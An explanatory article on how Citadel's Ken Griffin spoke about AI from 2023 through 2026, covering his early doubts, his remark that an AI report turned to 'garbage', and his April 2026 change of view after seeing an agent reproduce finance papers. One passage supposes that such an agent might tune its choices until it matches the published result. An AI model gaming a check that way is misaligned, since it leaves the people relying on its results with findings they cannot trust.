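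Part of that gain seems to have come from a portfolio of about $16 billion that Citadel bought in late July from Situational Awareness, a hedge fund in trouble. Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) called the portfolio "an unravelling AI bet" and gave Citadel its award for unwinding it at a profit. Griffin stayed awake for 40 hours during the purchase. Citadel then hedged the portfolio with index products and very large stocks, and sold more than $4 billion of shares in nearly 100 block trades over three weeks. A chatbot that makes reading lists would probably have added little to this work.

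## How does his 2023 enthusiasm compare with what he said later?

Through 2024 and 2025 Griffin spoke mostly about what AI could not do. By April 2026 he was saying that it was doing work Citadel used to give to people with master's degrees and PhDs. He did change his mind, but less than headlines suggested when they described him going from calling AI "garbage" to feeling depressed by its power. The "garbage" remark was narrower than the headlines implied, and he kept several of his doubts.

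### The doubts of 2024 and 2025

Griffin told CNBC in early 2024 that it was "just a fantasy" to think large language models would replace fund managers and decide which stocks to buy. Hedgeweek's *AI replacing fund managers is 'fantasy', says Citadel's Griffin* (2024) had appeared by 18 March, so the interview came before his other sceptical remarks of that year. According to Hedgeweek, he still said AI had made a "real difference" to the way Citadel invests, and he expected an "incremental gain" from LLMs in software development and in writing memos. This was much less enthusiastic than his talk of an "enormous amount of work" in March 2023, but it fits the 5 to 10% gain among Citadel's programmers that he reported that September.

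Griffin criticised other executives at the Milken Institute's conference in May 2024. He said that when he asked how they used AI, he got big smiles and enthusiastic answers "that have almost nothing to do with AI", according to Hetzner's *Ken Griffin is hitting pause on the AI hype* (2024).

On Friday 28 June 2024, Griffin spoke to Citadel's new interns in New York. (Hetzner says Monday, the day CNBC reported the talk.) He told them some people were convinced that within three years AI tools would do almost everything humans do. He doubted that the models would achieve "that type of breakthrough in the near future", NBC San Diego reported.

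His reason was that machine learning models do badly when regimes shift, as self-driving cars do in snow. He had made this argument about non-stationary systems at MIT in 2023, and it has the same weakness when he applies it to language models. Two weeks earlier Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had predicted "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" within a couple of years. She and Griffin could both be right, since a few specific tasks are far from almost everything, and twenty-two months later Griffin himself described a task of that kind.

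In October 2025, at his firms' annual Future of Global Markets conference, Griffin said that the AI community would have to show it could deliver "literally trillions of dollars of value", according to Citadel Securities' *A Conversation with Ken Griffin* (2025). He said that the personal computer had taken 50 years to change the world. He thought AI could take 20 or 30, according to Benzinga's *Ken Griffin Warns AI Boom Could Take Decades, Not Years* (2025).

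On 15 October he told a JPMorgan investor conference that generative AI clearly raised productivity, "but for uncovering alpha it just falls short". The event was closed to the media, so Bloomberg's *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets* (2025) relied on attendees. They also heard him say that the technology had not replaced Citadel's meaningful research, a claim that has held up less well than his other sceptical remarks.

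### What he called garbage at Davos

On 21 January 2026 Griffin spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos with Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist. They discussed a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Griffin did not endorse it. On whether AI was hype, he said "Of course," and argued that nobody would spend $500 billion on data centres in a single year without a promise to change the world.

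He also described reading an AI-written report that seemed insightful at the top but turned into "garbage" further down, according to *Citadel's CEO on the AI boom* (2026), first published in Business Insider. IBTimes UK's *Citadel's Ken Griffin Says AI Boom is Fueled by Hype* (2026) has the same story.

Later articles presented his criticism of one report as a criticism of AI in general. In May, Lichtenberg's *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as 'garbage'* (2026) quoted him as saying that once you dug beneath the surface of AI, "it's all garbage". In October, TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026) said that he had called AI garbage. But "all" could easily mean all the rest of the report. Even if he meant more than one report, he was criticising what AI then produced in white-collar work, and he told the same audience that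 AI would transform call centres and software development.

He made an exception for technology in general, which he said was having "a clear positive impact on the economy". That remark comes from The Motley Fool's *Billionaire Ken Griffin of Citadel Dropped a Can't-Miss, 2-Word Reality Check*, published about six months after Davos. The article still presents him as a sceptic and omits everything he had said in the spring.

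### The change in April 2026

Griffin changed his tone twelve weeks after Davos, at Stanford's business school. Press reports in May placed the talk in that month, but Stanford GSB's *Stanford Leadership Forum Showcases Lessons from the Global to the Local* (2026) dates his conversation there with the finance professor Amit Seru to 15 April.

*Citadel's Ken Griffin Says AI Is Now 'Real' After Years of Skepticism* (2026) quotes Griffin as saying, "For the first time, AI is real." He had gone home one Friday "actually fairly depressed" about the effect he expected AI to have on society. AI agents were doing in hours or days work that had taken people with master's degrees and PhDs in finance weeks or months.

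The gain in software engineering was smaller. He put it at 15, 20 or 25%, up from 5 to 10% in September 2023. With a gain of that size, a firm with 500 engineers could do the same work with 65 to 100 fewer, compared with 24 to 45 fewer on the old estimate. None of the reports explains how Citadel measured the gain, or whether the new figure includes the old one.

On 5 May he told CNBC (2026) that AI was "profoundly better" than it had been nine months earlier and had improved faster than he expected. He was much less excited about its impact so far, saying it had affected the real economy "modestly".

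The same day, at the Milken conference, Griffin said he had asked the heads of seven or eight of the world's largest companies how AI was transforming their businesses. They told him six or seven extraordinary stories, "none of which involved AI", according to Milken Institute's *Conversation with Citadel's Ken Griffin* (2026). Lichtenberg's May article leaves out that ending, which makes the stories look like part of the reason Griffin changed his mind. Griffin still thought the story was worth telling in June, when he apparently told it again and set it at a dinner about two years earlier, during his sceptical period.

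### An agent that reproduces finance papers

On 2 June 2026 Griffin explained in Goldman Sachs' *Citadel's Ken Griffin on AI, US-China Tensions, and US Data Centers* (2026) that he had gone home depressed because of an AI agent a colleague had built to reproduce academic finance papers. Citadel looks for trading ideas in these papers. Its young researchers with master's degrees and PhDs take six to eight weeks to reproduce one, while the agent took two to three hours on average.

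Griffin's example was a paper on whether stock buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, cause those shares to outperform. Suppose the paper finds that companies with large buybacks beat the market by 4% a year from 1990 to 2010. The agent would then do four things:

1. It reads the paper to find the exact rule: which companies count, how large a buyback has to be and how long to hold the shares.
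2. It reproduces the study by applying that rule to market data for the same years.
3. It checks its result against the published one. If it gets 1% instead of 4%, either it has made a mistake or the paper has left out something important.
4. It applies the rule out of sample, to data the paper did not use, such as the years from 2011 to 2025. If the 4% has vanished, the original result may have been luck, or too many investors may have read the paper.

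This is a good task for an agent because it can find many of its own mistakes by checking its work against the published result. The report that Griffin complained about at Davos presumably came with nothing to check it against, so he had to find the garbage himself.

The check can still fail. An agent might adjust its choices until it gets 4%, and a model that has read later research on buybacks may already know how the rule performed after 2010. The out-of-sample result has no published figure to match.

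Six to eight weeks is 240 to 320 working hours, so the agent is roughly 80 to 160 times as fast as a person. A researcher gets through about seven papers a year, while one copy of the agent running day and night would get through about 3,500. If every idea in those papers were worthless and one in twenty passed the test by luck, Citadel would end up with about 175 false discoveries, and somebody would still have to decide which results to trade on.

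Griffin said the agent had led to "no reduction to headcount" at Citadel, because its staff had plenty of other problems to work on. This is believable even if the agent is as fast as he says. If a researcher spends a tenth of her time reproducing papers, an agent that did it instantly would raise her output by only about 11%.

All of this comes from Griffin's own description. No outside evaluation of the agent is public, nor is its error rate or the name of its underlying model. Griffin said that Citadel finds a few ideas in this kind of work, and that a few ideas "could be worth quite a bit of money", but he did not claim that the agent had found a profitable trade.

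### A bubble with lasting winners

On 20 October 2026, back at the Future of Global Markets conference, Griffin said investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. American companies had been "very uneven" at getting value from AI models and were looking harder at what they spent on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel's Ken Griffin warns AI is 'almost certainly' in a bubble*.

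He said that radical changes in an economy generally come with bubbles, and that the companies that survive them lead their markets for decades, so he did not mean that AI was worthless. Amazon was one such survivor of the dot-com crash, and he wished he had kept his shares in it.

He also expected a "golden era for entrepreneurs", because AI was weakening the competitive advantages that protect established companies from newcomers. In June he had mentioned a friend of a friend whose startup would normally need 30 or 40 people but ran on a few, with AI agents doing the rest of the work.

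Citadel is an established company too, but Griffin did not seem to think its own advantage was eroding. According to 赵's *对冲基金界乔丹*, a Chinese report on the October event, he said the firm's edge still came from its people's creativity, originality and analysis, and warned against outsourcing human judgement. The paper agent casts some doubt on this, because if Citadel can test a published idea in an afternoon, a small rival with a good agent can too.

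In June he thought stock pickers would need "a really similar set of skills", but that the market would reward different uses of them. He said credit card data and AI had made it much harder to profit from guessing whether a company would beat its quarterly forecasts, because so many investors could now work it out. People who could see which products would change society over several years would become more valuable. He had said something similar in 2023, when he preferred a conversation about a new product to credit card data. An agent that tests old papers doesn't directly threaten the ability to spot such products, though a better agent might.

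### Which views moved?

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 to January 2026 | April to October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 to 10% gain | "Incremental gain" at first; would transform software development | 15 to 25% gain | Estimate rose |
| Routine text | Would write a better routine lease than a young lawyer | Some help with memos; one report turned into "garbage" | Rewrites emails better than people do | Dipped, then recovered |
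| White-collar jobs | At risk, but "not that fast" | Doubted that AI would do almost everything within three years | Threat already "playing out" | Moved by April 2026 |
| Investment research and alpha | Machine learning less helpful over long horizons | Raised productivity but fell short on alpha | Agents do PhD-level research tasks; people still supply the edge | Moved on research, held on alpha |
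| Market hype | Near-term hype a "terrible mistake" | "Of course" it was hype | "Almost certainly" a bubble | Held |

At Milken in May 2026, Griffin repeated a comparison he had made in the spring of 2023 between AI's danger to white-collar workers and what trade with China did to factory towns. This time his example was book translators, whose jobs he said AI had "largely eliminated", though he gave no figures. He said a translator might be 55 and have done nothing else for 30 years, and he thought the country did too little to help such people retrain. He also expected AI to create many new kinds of job.

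### Why did his view change?

Some of Griffin's remarks seem to contradict each other but are about different things. AI can fall short at finding alpha and still save a researcher six weeks. The Deep Dive's *Citadel's Ken Griffin Recasts AI Risk Inside High Finance* makes a similar point, that AI may be unproven as a source of alpha and still change the cost of looking for it. In 2026, Griffin didn't withdraw his view that an LLM can't replace a fund manager.

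But he contradicted himself on research. In October 2025 he said the technology had not replaced Citadel's meaningful research, and six months later he said agents were doing work that Citadel used to give to PhDs. He also changed his mind about speed. He had said the technology might need 20 or 30 years, but by June 2026 he said it was filling in moats "at lightning speed".

Better tools are the most convincing reason for both changes, and the one Griffin gives himself. He told CNBC that the pace of development had caught most people, including him, "a bit flat-footed". The timing complicates this slightly, though. At Stanford he compared AI with what it had been nine months earlier, in July 2025, but six months into that period, at Davos, he was still unimpressed. Perhaps most of the improvement came after January, or perhaps the models were already good enough and he had not yet seen anyone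 at Citadel use them well. He was finally impressed by a particular agent, which a colleague had to build first.

Griffin also came to use the word "AI" more narrowly. When he said in early 2024 that AI had made a "real difference" to Citadel's investing, he can hardly have meant only chatbots. In June 2026 he said Citadel had been a huge user of machine learning for about a decade, and he gave self-driving cars and even using ChatGPT to rewrite an email as examples of machine learning. Lichtenberg's *Ken Griffin says everyone is misinterpreting the AI revolution* (2026) takes Griffin's "AI" to mean something close to agents. If so, it is less surprising that AI became "real" for the first time in 2026, since agents that could do this work were new.

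This helps explain how he could praise technology and doubt AI in the same conversation. It explains less about the change in April, because he was already separating AI from other technology at Milken in 2024, and a new definition does not explain how anyone could reproduce a paper faster.

His audiences and interests may also have played a part, though this is inference, as he has not said so. In June 2024 he told new recruits that AI would not soon make them obsolete. In October 2025 he told investors, who pay hedge funds to find alpha, that generative AI could not find it. In June 2026 he told a Goldman Sachs audience that included hedge fund investors about a brilliant agent that had not put anyone out of work. All three messages suited Citadel. Self-interest fits his doubts and his enthusiasm about equally well, so it can't explain why he moved from one to the other.

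A rough comparison of his conference appearances suggests that what he said depended more on the date and the subject than on the audience. He spoke at the Future of Global Markets conference in 2025 and 2026, presumably to similar audiences, but his message about the speed of change was very different. At Milken he made the same complaint about executives in 2024 and 2026. He also didn't always tell recruits what they wanted to hear. In 2023 he told interns that the days of getting by as a good programmer were numbered.

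Self-interest better explains the view that Griffin never changed. Citadel charges clients for the judgement of the people it hires, so in any of these years he would have had a reason to call that judgement irreplaceable.
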